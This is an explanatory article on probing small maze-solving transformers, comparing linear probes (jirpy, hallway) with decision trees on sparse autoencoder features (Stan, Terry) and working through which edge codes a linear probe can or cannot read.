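# Why a linear probe can miss maze edges that a decision tree finds in a transformer

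## How a transformer reads a maze, and how probes read the transformer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, which are its internal numbers, to find out whether they encode some fact about the network's input, such as the grammatical role of a word or the position of a piece on a game board. If the probe predicts the fact correctly on new inputs, the activations encode it, or something that closely tracks it, in a form that this kind of classifier can use. If the probe fails, the fact may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

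Mazes make a good test case because their structure is exact and the right answer is never in doubt. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that share several authors. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained two small maze-solving networks, jirpy and hallway, and used linear probes to look for representations of the maze inside them. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two bigger networks, Stan and Terry, and examined them with decision trees and a sparse autoencoder. All four networks are transformers, like current language models, but they are far smaller. Even Stan and Terry have only about 19 million parameters.

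### A maze as a string of tokens

Both studies use mazes from maze-dataset, a software library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) present in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. Each maze is a square grid of cells, and (0,1) stands for the cell in row 0, column 1. An edge is an open connection between two neighbouring cells, and a wall is a missing edge. The usual generator is randomised depth-first search, which moves from cell to cell, opens an edge whenever it enters a new cell, and backs up when the current cell has no unvisited neighbours. If it runs to the end, it reaches every cell and never closes a loop, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. Such a maze on n × n cells has n² − 1 edges, so a 5×5 maze has 24 and a 3×3 maze has 8.

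Here is a 3×3 maze in roughly the form in which the transformer receives it, with ↔ for the arrow token:

```
edges    (1,0) ↔ (2,0) ;   (0,2) ↔ (0,1) ;   (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ;
         (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ;   (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ;   (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ;
         (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ;   (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ;
origin   (0,0)
target   (2,1)
path     (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1)
```

In the real text, special marker tokens open and close each of the four parts. Each cell is a single token, which is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so the tokens themselves don't show that (0,1) is next to (0,2). The library shuffles the edges. Each edge takes up four tokens: a cell, an arrow, the other cell and a semicolon. If the marker that opens the edge list is at position 0, the semicolons are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, which are called the separator positions. The marker that opens the path comes after the whole description,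 at position 40 in this maze. From this path-start position, the network writes its path one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of its input.

Walls never appear in this text, although the maze-dataset documentation describes a setting that lists walls instead. The network has to infer a wall from a missing edge, and because the edges are listed in random order, it is often impossible to confirm that an edge is missing until the list ends.

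### From tokens to vectors

A transformer does arithmetic on vectors, so its first step is to look up a vector for each token. In Stan and Terry this is a list of 512 numbers, which training has set. From then on there is one vector per position, and the network updates these vectors through a stack of layers, six of them in Stan and Terry. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the updating as a running sum:

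new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. They can therefore copy the vector at any layer and position and look for information about the maze in it.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes how attention moves information from one position to another. A layer has several attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position m, the head takes the dot product of the query at m with the key at every position n up to m (a mask blocks later positions), divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and converts the scores into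 positive weights that sum to 1. It then averages the values using these weights, and a final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

Every semicolon starts with the same token vector, which contains nothing about any cell. For the vector at a semicolon to represent an edge, attention has to bring in the two cells from one and three positions back. Spies and colleagues saw this pattern in three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's.

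To do this a head has to tell positions apart, and token vectors are no help there, since a cell has the same token vector wherever it turns up. Stan and Terry solve the problem differently. Stan has learned position encodings: a table with one trainable vector for each position, which the network adds to the token vector at the very start. Terry has rotary encodings, a method from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, which adds nothing to the stream. Instead, each head splits the query at position m into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to m. It rotates the key at position n in the same way, in proportion to n. Writing R for the rotation, q for the query and k for the key, the dot product becomes

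(Rₘ q) · (Rₙ k) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘ k)

so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding has since become a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data, according to Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*.

This difference matters when probing the residual stream. In Stan, the vector at a semicolon starts with a component that encodes its position, such as 12, and because of the shuffling, the same edge appears at different positions in different mazes. Terry's vector starts without this component. The difference also shows in the parameter counts, where Stan has 262,144 more than Terry, exactly the size of a table with 512 numbers for each of 512 positions.

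### Linear probes

A linear probe computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. With x for the activation vector, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a single number, the probe predicts "yes" when

w · x + b > 0

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers. To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the vector x from one chosen position and layer each time, and labels it with the true answer. The probe computes a score s = w · x + b and converts it into a probability of "yes" with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true answer). This loss is convex in w and b, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

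Training a probe does not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. They also warn that a probe with too many inputs can overfit, so its accuracy should be measured on held-out examples. A fact is linearly decodable at a given position and layer, on a given set of inputs, if some linear probe can read it there.

For jirpy and hallway, Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer, cell and direction, with four directions per cell. Every probe takes the vector at the path-start position as input. The probes predict walls rather than edges, with a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to b = −0.5 in the formula above. A 3×3 maze would need 36 probes per layer. Twelve would face the outer border, where there is always a wall, and the other 24 would cover the 12 possible edges from both sides.

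### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, rather than by adding coordinates together. Each test checks whether a coordinate j is above a threshold t, and the result determines either the next test or the final prediction.

The usual procedure for growing a decision tree is greedy, meaning that it picks the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. It starts with all the training examples in one group, tries every coordinate with every useful threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the purest pair of groups. It then repeats this inside each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" examples in the group. The index is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group.

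A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so its performance depends heavily on the choice of coordinates, which is more or less arbitrary in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the network's behaviour. A linear probe can work just as well after the rotation because its weights can rotate too, but a tree can fail because a fact that was on one coordinate may now be spread thinly over all 512.

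### Sparse autoencoders

Spies and colleagues therefore did not have to rely on the raw coordinates. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. In the standard form, the encoder computes feature number i as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

which is a linear score with everything below zero cut off. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ per feature, each in proportion to how active the feature is, plus a constant vector a:

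x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes features towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. Training uses no labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand that the features should be edges.

The autoencoders for Stan and Terry each have 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the stream. On average, about 28 are active at once in Stan and about 21 in Terry. The autoencoders are this large to allow for superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The maze edges alone may not require superposition, since the largest grid in the study, 7×7, has 84 possible edges, and 512 dimensions have room for 84 separate directions. But the same vectors also have to carry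 the cells, the target and the path, and in Stan's case the positions.

The next step uses labels. For each possible edge, Spies and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether the edge is present, using the feature list at the semicolon that closes the edge.

### One edge, from tokens to answers

Take the third edge in the maze above, (1,1) ↔ (0,1), whose semicolon sits at position 12. To keep the numbers small, suppose a toy network with three numbers per vector and no position encodings. Cell (1,1) has the vector (1, 0, 0), cell (0,1) has (0, 1, 0), the semicolon has (0, 0, 1), and every other cell has only zeros. Two attention heads copy the two cells' vectors into the semicolon unchanged. The residual stream at position 12 is then

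(0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1)

The same sum gives the vectors at the other seven semicolons. The table also shows the score of a linear probe with w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −1.5, and the value of one sparse autoencoder feature.

| Edge before the semicolon | Vector x | Linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Feature max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) ↔ (0,1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,2) ↔ (0,1) and (0,0) ↔ (0,1) | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
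| (1,1) ↔ (1,0) | (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| the other four | (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 | 0 |

The linear score is above zero only at the correct semicolon. A tree on the raw vector also isolates that semicolon, using two splits. At the start, one semicolon in eight is a "yes", so the impurity is about 0.22. Splitting on x₁ lowers the average impurity (weighted by group size) to 0.125, while splitting on x₂ lowers it only to about 0.167. Splitting on x₃ doesn't help because its value is the same at every semicolon. The greedy procedure therefore splits on x₁ first, which leaves two semicolons on the "yes" side, and then splits on x₂ to separate them.

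A decision tree on the autoencoder's feature needs to test only whether the feature is above 0.5. The feature is above 0.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, so the tree makes the same classifications as the linear probe, with weights supplied by the autoencoder.

The tools give the same result here because the toy network is so neatly organized. In a trained network, a linear probe may do badly while a decision tree on autoencoder features finds the edges, and the two may have been applied to different positions or different models. What can we conclude about the network when one probe succeeds and another fails?

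## What the linear probes and the decision trees found

The linear probes did well on jirpy and badly on hallway. The decision trees did well on Stan and Terry, but no linear probes are reported for those two. The maze evidence therefore only partly supports the summary that linear probes failed and decision trees succeeded.

### Jirpy and hallway

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many transformers and looked closely at two. Jirpy, the best of them at complicated mazes, has about 9.6 million parameters, 12 layers and 256 numbers per vector. Hallway has about 1.2 million parameters, 6 layers and 128 numbers per vector. Jirpy was trained on mazes with many forks, while hallway was trained on "forkless" mazes, single corridors where the only real decision was which way to set off. The researchers computed jirpy's loss on only the path tokens, but hallway's on the whole sequence, including the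 edge list.

On new 6×6 mazes generated by depth-first search, jirpy wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time and hallway 24.2%. Even on 6×6 forkless mazes, which are just corridors, hallway got only 38.3% exactly right. Jirpy reached the target in 99.2% of the depth-first mazes but kept to open edges in only 84.0%, so in at least 15% of them it reached the target by an illegal route.

The two models differ even more in their probe results. Averaged over 15,000 mazes, jirpy's wall probes at the path-start position were most accurate at layer 2 and lost accuracy in later layers. Among the other models in the sweep that, like jirpy, solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90%, four fifths peaked at layer 2 and the rest at layer 3. In hallway, the team found no clear linear representation of the maze.

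The paper describes jirpy's maze as fully recoverable from one vector, which slightly overstates how well probes in this range perform. A 6×6 maze takes 144 probes per layer, and at 90% accuracy about 14 of them are wrong in each maze.

The Tuned Lens, a different method, also points to layer 2. It fits a linear map from each layer's vectors to those of the final layer, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied it to the cells in 50 paths that jirpy generated. After layer 2, cells joined to the current cell by an open edge became more likely as the next step, relative to cells that were only adjacent on the grid. But those vectors come from positions inside the path, so this result can't confirm what the path-start vector contains.

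The team also fitted probes to saved copies of both models from different points in training. Jirpy's probe accuracy rose fastest when its maze-solving was improving fastest. The team calls this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the model uses the map. That seems right, since almost anything a model learns while it is improving will improve over the same periods.

The very best models in the sweep had a linearly decodable map of the maze, but some models did well without one. In models that performed poorly, the probes often worked best at later layers, and probe accuracy never got above 80%.

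### How much can a probe get by guessing?

Always guessing that neighbouring cells are connected would achieve part of the 80% accuracy, because most pairs are connected. A complete depth-first maze on 6×6 cells has 35 edges, as does the sample maze in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), a forum post where the same team set out its plans. The grid has 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, so the other 25 pairs have a wall between them.

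Of the 144 probes, 24 face the outer border and the other 120 cover the 60 pairs from both sides. Suppose that every border probe always answers "wall" and every inner probe always answers "open", whatever the maze. The border probes are right 24 times out of 24, and the inner probes are right 2 × 35 = 70 times out of 120. Together that makes

(24 + 70) / 144 = 94 / 144 ≈ 65%

For a complete n × n maze, the same count gives (4n + 2(n² − 1)) / 4n², which is 78% at 3×3 and 63% at 7×7. Guessing can do slightly better than this if some edges are open in fewer than half of the mazes, because "wall" is then the better constant guess for those probes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the border effect in an appendix.

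Leaving out the border probes makes the comparison fairer. If the border probes are perfect, an overall score of 80% means 76% on the inner probes, and 90% means 88%. A constant guess gets 58% on the inner probes. So a weak model at the 80% ceiling would still have had some information about the maze in its path-start vector, but one closer to 65% might have had none.

The baseline also depends on the kind of maze. Jirpy's training mazes were dense only inside 6×6 subgrids, and any cells outside them would add more walls that never change. Forkless mazes change the baseline more. If a corridor runs through 12 cells of a 6×6 grid, it has 11 edges, so only 22 of the 144 labels are "open", and probes that always predict "wall" score 85%. Comparing hallway's accuracy with jirpy's, or either one with 65%, therefore requires checking which mazes went into the average.

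### Does hallway have no map?

On a poster for *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues conclude that world models don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. In this literature, a world model is an internal representation of how the model's environment is laid out. Their conclusion goes further than the probe results support. The probes found no clear linear representation of the maze's edges in the path-start vector, but hallway may still represent them in another form or at another position.

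There is some evidence that the hallway model uses information about the maze's edges. Its last layer has an attention head that the researchers call an adjacency head. While the model writes a path, this head attends mostly to cells one open edge away from the current cell. In 200 samples, plots of its attention were much cleaner against distance along the maze's open edges than against grid distance. A neighbour behind a wall is just as close on the grid as a neighbour through an open edge, so a head that favours the open one must get information about the edges from somewhere.

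The model could get this information without a map. In their forum post, tilmanr and colleagues had already guessed at a circuit that starts from the current cell, finds the other places where that cell occurs in the edge list, and picks out the cell on the other side of the arrow. A model with this circuit would look up edges as it went and would not need to collect the whole maze at the path-start position. Nobody has shown that hallway works this way, but it would explain both the failed probes and the adjacency head.

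The cause of the difference between the two models is also unclear. The poster's explanation is that hallway was trained to follow corridors, while jirpy was trained to solve mazes. But hallway is also about an eighth of jirpy's size, has half the layers, was trained with a different loss, and makes far more mistakes. To show that the task caused the difference, someone would have to train a jirpy-sized model on forkless mazes and probe it.

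### How Stan and Terry collect an edge

Spies and colleagues (December 2024, revised March 2025) examined what the attention heads were doing before they examined what the resulting vectors contained. They trained their models on complete 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 mazes, all placed inside a 7×7 grid. Stan and Terry, the best models in the sweep for their respective position encodings, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

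In Stan's first layer, different heads bring an edge's two cells to its semicolon. Here, a cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Moving to a neighbouring cell changes that sum by one, so every edge has one even cell and one odd cell. One head attends mainly to the even cell and another mainly to the odd one, while a third splits its attention and sometimes fills in for the odd-cell head. For the edge (1,1) ↔ (0,1), the even-cell head would pick up (1,1) and the odd-cell head would pick up (0,1), whichever cell comes first in the text.

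Spies and colleagues traced this to the queries and keys. In the even-cell head, the semicolon's query matches the keys of even cells, and the position encodings increase attention to tokens one and three places back. Terry's heads also gather the cells but divide them less neatly, and each head apparently specialises in even or odd cells in one region of the grid.

Stan's arrangement breaks down in long lists. After about position 100, the heads shift their attention from one and three places back to five and seven places back, where the cells of the previous edge are. A complete 5×5 maze has its last semicolon at position 96, so the shift starts just past the end of such a list. Beyond that point, a semicolon in Stan may well carry the wrong edge, and a probe that expects the right one there would fail even though that edge is in the vector four places later.

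### From autoencoder features to edges

The team trained its sparse autoencoders on vectors taken straight after the first layer. To check that the autoencoders had kept what mattered, they replaced the real vectors with the reconstructed ones and ran the rest of the network. The average error on the tokens stayed the same to two decimals, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. This is a much weaker test for Terry, because replacing the vectors with zeros raised Terry's error only to 8.52, while it raised Stan's to 8.61.

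Spies and colleagues next tried to find which of the 2,048 features marked each edge. They first compared the features of mazes that had a certain edge with those of mazes that didn't, but this worked for only some edges. Adding an edge can change the correct path, which also changes the features related to the path. The features that marked edges also differed in how much they changed. The team therefore trained decision trees on 10,000 examples per edge, half with the edge and half without.

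In Terry, each tree needed one feature. Spies and colleagues plot the accuracy for every edge on the maze grid and describe a single feature as encoding an edge "almost perfectly". In Stan, the trees used two features per edge: one specific to that edge, and feature 1422, which was the same for all edges. Spies and colleagues describe feature 1422 as a somewhat generic semicolon feature. They call the combination a compositional code, referred to here as a two-feature code. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same kind of code, so it is probably not an accident of one autoencoder's training.

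For the edge (4,4) ↔ (4,5), the inputs that most strongly activated Stan's specific feature were semicolons that closed this edge, in whichever order the text gave its two cells. The inputs that most strongly activated the generic feature had no such obvious pattern. Its strongest activation was also much weaker, about 1.5 compared with 12 for the specific feature.

Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan needs two features where Terry needs one because Stan, with its learned position encodings, doesn't fully separate the edge from the position. This is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind, and the two also differ in their number of heads. Testing it would take several more transformers, some with learned positions and some with rotary ones, rather than a second autoencoder on the same transformer.

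The claim that the attention heads produce the features has better support. The authors worked out what the three heads in Stan write into the stream for each edge, and compared its direction with the directions of the autoencoder features. The match was good, but only once they combined the specific feature with −0.6 times the generic one. They chose −0.6 because it gave the best match, but they used the same value for every edge, and tuning a single number leaves little room to create a false match in a space of 512 dimensions.

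They also replaced one head's output at the semicolon of a given edge with its average from mazes that lacked the edge, using 500 examples, and measured the effect on the edge's features. In Stan, each feature depended on the heads that handle its cells. In Terry, the replacement also had clear effects, but it was hard to see a pattern in which head mattered for which edge. This is a little odd, because Terry's features are cleaner than Stan's.

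### What were the negative examples?

Spies and colleagues don't describe how they got the 5,000 examples without the edge for training the trees. For a positive example, the features can be recorded at the semicolon that closes the edge in the maze's list. But an edge that isn't in the maze isn't in the list either, so it has no semicolon, as they note in a footnote about another experiment.

They most likely came from semicolons that close other edges. In that case, the tree only has to decide whether the edge just listed was, say, (1,1) ↔ (0,1), which is a much narrower task than knowing the maze. A vector that contains two cells is enough for this, without any information about walls. The linear probes of 2023 had to decide whether there was a wall at a given place, using a single vector that had to serve for every place in the maze.

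The choice of negative examples also affects how impressive a high score would be. Suppose a feature responds to the cell (1,1) alone and ignores the other end of the edge. A 5×5 grid has 40 possible edges, and four of them touch (1,1). The feature would correctly accept the target edge and wrongly accept the other three. If the negative examples came evenly from the other 39 edges, it would be wrong on 3 in 39 of them, and its accuracy on a balanced set would be

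½ × 1 + ½ × 36/39 ≈ 96%

Even 96% wouldn't prove that a feature marks an edge rather than just one of its cells, unless the negative examples included many edges that share a cell with the target. But Spies and colleagues report that an edge's feature is almost always exactly zero at the semicolons of other edges, which would not be true of a feature that marked only one cell.

That helps for Terry but makes Stan more confusing. If Stan's specific feature is zero at nearly all the other semicolons, a single threshold on it should pick out the edge, and feature 1422 should be unnecessary. If feature 1422 had the same value at every semicolon, no tree would split on it, because the split wouldn't separate anything. Yet it appears in the trees for all edges. It may vary with position in the list, which would fit the paper's explanation. Some of the negative examples may also have come from tokens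 that weren't semicolons of edges. Knowing how the negative examples were chosen, and how much accuracy each tree loses without feature 1422, would probably settle the question.

### Three claims in one

Set side by side, the two sets of probes have almost nothing in common except the mazes.

| | Linear probes (2023) | Decision trees (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | jirpy, hallway and others from a sweep | Stan and Terry |
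| Position | path-start, after the whole description | the semicolon that closes the edge |
| Layer | every layer, with jirpy's best at layer 2 | after the first layer |
| Input to the probe | the raw vector (256 numbers in jirpy, 128 in hallway) | 2,048 autoencoder features |
| Label | is there a wall on this side of this cell? | is this edge present? |
| Examples without the edge | mazes with a wall there | not described |
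| Score from constant guessing | about 65% on complete 6×6 mazes | 50% |

"Linear probes failed on mazes" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

It might mean that linear probes can't decode maze edges. Jirpy is a plain counterexample. Terry is very likely another, although nobody fitted a linear probe to it. As in the toy network, a tree that tests a single feature of a standard autoencoder makes the same decisions as a linear probe. If one feature is enough to find an edge in Terry, then the edge is linearly decodable at its semicolon, with the tree's own accuracy. (Stan's pair of features needs a closer look before anyone can say the same of it.)

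It might mean that linear probes decode the maze in some models and not in others. The 2023 sweep found this, and it is the best supported of the three readings. The finding applies to wall probes at the path-start position and doesn't show what the unsuccessful models had at their semicolons.

Or it might mean that the probes found directions in the stream that researchers couldn't use to change the model's path. Spies and colleagues write that earlier work "struggled to intervene" on features from linear probes, and they blame Stan-style codes with a shared semicolon feature. They cite *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings version of the 2023 study. Its abstract describes the linear representation and when it forms in training, but doesn't mention steering. The 2023 paper reports no steering experiment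 either, and lists interventions as future work. The two teams overlap, so Spies and colleagues are well placed to know what went wrong. But they give no numbers, so readers can't tell how many directions the team tried, in which models, or how poorly those directions worked.

Only the last of these complaints is about steering, and it seems to be the one that motivated the move to autoencoders. A probe can decode well and still fail to steer. Spies and colleagues also say that autoencoders are "generally better suited than linear probes to isolate" world models. This may be right about finding features that change behaviour, but their experiments don't test whether it is right about decoding.

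### The missing comparison

A matched comparison would give the linear probes and the decision trees the same activations, labels, training examples and test examples. For Stan, this would take very little computing, because the trees already have 10,000 examples per edge and linear probes could be fitted to the raw vectors behind those examples. The result would show whether linear probes can't find Stan's edges or just hadn't been tried. The reverse comparison would take more work. It would involve training an autoencoder on jirpy's or hallway's path-start vectors and testing whether trees can recover the walls from the autoencoder's features. This would be especially interesting for hallway, since the linear probes found so little there.

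The authors report neither version, and there seems to be no later study or forum report of one. In the comments on tilmanr and colleagues' post, one reader said they planned to predict the team's findings and hoped to replicate them, but the thread has no results.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the work on Stan and Terry and uses the same maze library, but it tests the answers of large commercial language models, not their activations. Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to reason step by step, solved 86% of 5×5 mazes given as edge lists and 34% of those drawn as grids. This gap indicates how much the input format matters, but it can't help us choose between two probes.

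The closest thing to a matched comparison is *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, in which Zhang (2026) trained a transformer on 6×6 Othello and used both linear probes and decision trees on it. But Zhang's trees work in the opposite direction from the maze trees. They take yes-or-no facts about the game as inputs and predict whether an autoencoder feature is active. A high score therefore means that the feature has a simple description, not that a tree could recover the board from the features.

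Zhang's Othello results are a reason for caution about trying the maze trees at the path-start position. In layer 0, trees described 35.8% of the autoencoder features almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99, where F1 combines false alarms and misses). By layer 5, they described only 6.8% that well. The maze trees have only been tried on features from just after the first layer, at tokens where two cells have just arrived. If mazes resemble Othello in this respect, features from deeper layers could be much harder to match with single edges.

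## Which codes a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can read a fact if the activation vectors where the fact is true are linearly separable from those where it is false, meaning that a flat boundary divides the two groups. The boundary is the set of points where w · x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in the 512 dimensions of Stan and Terry.

Whether a boundary exists depends on the groups' convex hulls. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A probe gives a weighted average of two points the same weighted average of their scores:

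w · (αp + (1 − α)q) + b = α(w · p + b) + (1 − α)(w · q + b)

If a linear probe scores every "yes" example above zero, it also scores every point in the "yes" hull above zero. Likewise, if it scores every "no" example at zero or less, it scores the whole "no" hull at zero or less. A point in both hulls would need a score that meets both conditions, so no flat boundary can separate groups whose hulls share a point. If the hulls of two finite groups don't share a point, a flat boundary can always separate the groups. One such boundary runs halfway between the two hulls' closest points, at right angles to the line that joins them.

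A linear probe can still classify nearly every example correctly if only a few lie where the two classes' convex hulls overlap. A small sample can also be linearly separable by chance, because a hyperplane in 512 dimensions can split almost any 513 points into any two groups. The 10,000 examples per edge that Spies and colleagues gave their decision trees would be far too many to separate by chance.

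### Four ways to store an edge

Suppose two numbers in a semicolon's vector, x and y, together mark one particular edge. Here are four codes a network could use.

| Code | "Yes" examples | "No" examples | Flat boundary | A tree that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary AND | (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | x + y = 1.5 | two splits |
| Graded AND | (1.1, 1.1) | (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) | none | two splits |
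| XOR | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | none | three splits, depth two |
| Ring | points at distance 2 from the centre | points within distance 1 of the centre | none | four splits |

The toy network from earlier used binary AND, with one number for each end of the edge. The sum x + y is 2 when both ends are right and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. For AND over k binary values, the threshold is k − 0.5. A network can therefore mark an edge with two features together, and a linear probe can still read it.

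Graded AND is harder. Here x and y can take any strength, and the edge is present when both are above 1. A tree tests x > 1 and then y > 1. A linear probe can't do it, because the "yes" point lies inside the triangle of "no" points:

(1.1, 1.1) = 0.78 × (0, 0) + 0.11 × (10, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 10)

The code is not linear because a weak "yes" example lies among strong "no" examples. If both numbers were always above 5 when the edge was present, x + y would be above 10 for every "yes" example and at most 10 for these "no" examples, so a linear probe could separate them.

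A network would use an XOR ("one or the other but not both") code if it stored an edge bit x, flipped x at every second semicolon, and set a parity bit y to 1 wherever it had flipped x. The edge is present when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the two "yes" points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also halfway between the two "no" points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the hulls overlap.

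If the four combinations are equally common, a linear score ranks the examples no better than chance. The two "yes" scores have the same total as the two "no" scores, so if one "yes" has the highest score, the other must have the lowest. The AUC, the chance that a random "yes" outscores a random "no", is therefore exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Some linear boundaries still get three of the four points right, but training by cross-entropy has its minimum at w = 0 and b = 0, where the probe gives every example a probability of one half.

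A tree of depth two can compute XOR by testing y and then testing x on each branch. Greedy growing may not find this tree, because splitting first on either x or y leaves two groups that are each half "yes", with the same impurity of 0.5 as before. With 2,048 features to choose from, the first split would probably use an unrelated feature that looked slightly useful by chance. Limiting the data to semicolons where the network doesn't flip x would remove the problem, since x alone gives the answer there. This is one reason to define "linearly decodable" for a stated set of inputs.

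In the ring code, the "yes" examples surround the "no" examples. The "yes" points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) average to the centre, so the hulls of the two classes overlap. A tree can separate the classes by answering "yes" whenever x or y is above 1.2 or below −1.2. This works because no point within distance 1 of the centre has a coordinate that large, while every point at distance 2 has at least one coordinate with an absolute value of 1.41 or more. Growing the tree greedily works here because a single split, such as x > 1.2, already produces a group containing only "yes" examples. A linear probe would also succeed if it were given x² + y² as an extra input.

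### What a one-feature tree proves

A decision tree on autoencoder features is in general a nonlinear classifier. A tree that tests one feature against one threshold is an exception. Write the feature as f = max(0, w · x + c), and suppose the tree answers "yes" when f > t, with t at least 0. If w · x + c is above t, then it is positive, so f equals it and is above t as well. In the other direction, if f is above t, then f is positive, so it must equal w · x + c. Therefore

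f > t exactly when w · x + (c − t) > 0

and the right-hand side is a linear probe on the raw activations, with b = c − t. (A negative threshold would be useless because f is never below zero.)

Terry's trees needed one feature per edge. If each tree uses a single threshold, then for every edge a linear probe at the same position and layer can give the same answer as the tree on every example. The probe's weights are a row of the autoencoder's encoder, so it needs no training. A probe trained on the labels might learn different weights and do a little better or worse.

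The equivalence assumes a standard encoder. Spies and colleagues don't give their encoder's formula, but they use a sparsity penalty, which suggests the standard one. The argument also holds for JumpReLU encoders, which set a feature to zero below a learned cut-off, because a feature is still active exactly when one weighted sum is high enough. It fails for TopK encoders, which keep only the k strongest features of each vector, because whether a feature is kept also depends on the others.

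A linear probe can also fail when a rule combines two features. Take f₁ = max(0, z) and f₂ = max(0, −z), where z is a weighted sum of the activations. Then f₁ + f₂ = |z|, so the rule f₁ + f₂ > 1 holds when z is above 1 or below −1, and no single threshold on z can pick out both ranges while excluding the values between them.

### Is Stan's code nonlinear?

If one of Stan's trees outputs "yes" when its edge-specific feature and the shared feature 1422 are both above their thresholds, its "yes" region is a wedge bounded by two hyperplanes. A single hyperplane might separate the "yes" and "no" examples just as well, depending on where they lie. The code is linear if the examples resemble binary AND, but it may not be if they resemble graded AND with weak "yes" examples.

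To find out whether Stan's code for that edge is linear, someone would have to record two numbers for each training example, u = w₁ · x + c₁ for the specific feature and v = w₂ · x + c₂ for the generic one, before the encoder cuts off negative values. A weighted sum of u and v is still a weighted sum of the raw activations, which isn't true after the cut. The code is linear if a straight line on a plot of u against v separates the examples with the edge from those without it.

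If no line separates the examples in two dimensions, the other 510 might still help. The decisive test is then to fit a linear probe well on all 512 dimensions and compare it with the tree on the same held-out examples. If the probe does clearly worse, that would be good evidence of a nonlinear code. It would also help to test a single threshold on the specific feature. If that does as well as the full tree, the argument for Terry also applies to Stan.

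Stan's code is probably linear too. The specific feature is nearly always zero at other edges' semicolons, so one threshold on it may be enough to detect its edge. The combination that best matched the attention heads' output, the specific feature minus 0.6 times the generic one, is also a single direction per edge, as a linear code would have. But neither finding measures separability, and the specific feature may sometimes be weak when its edge is present.

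### Why trees need the right coordinates

A tree tests one coordinate at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. If points are spread evenly over a unit square and labelled "yes" when x + y > 1, a linear probe gets every point right, while a single split gets 75%. A bigger tree can cut the square into n vertical strips and set a threshold on y in each, but this staircase gets one point in 4n wrong. Reaching 99% takes 25 strips and 49 splits. Rotating the square by 45 degrees would let one split classify every point correctly.

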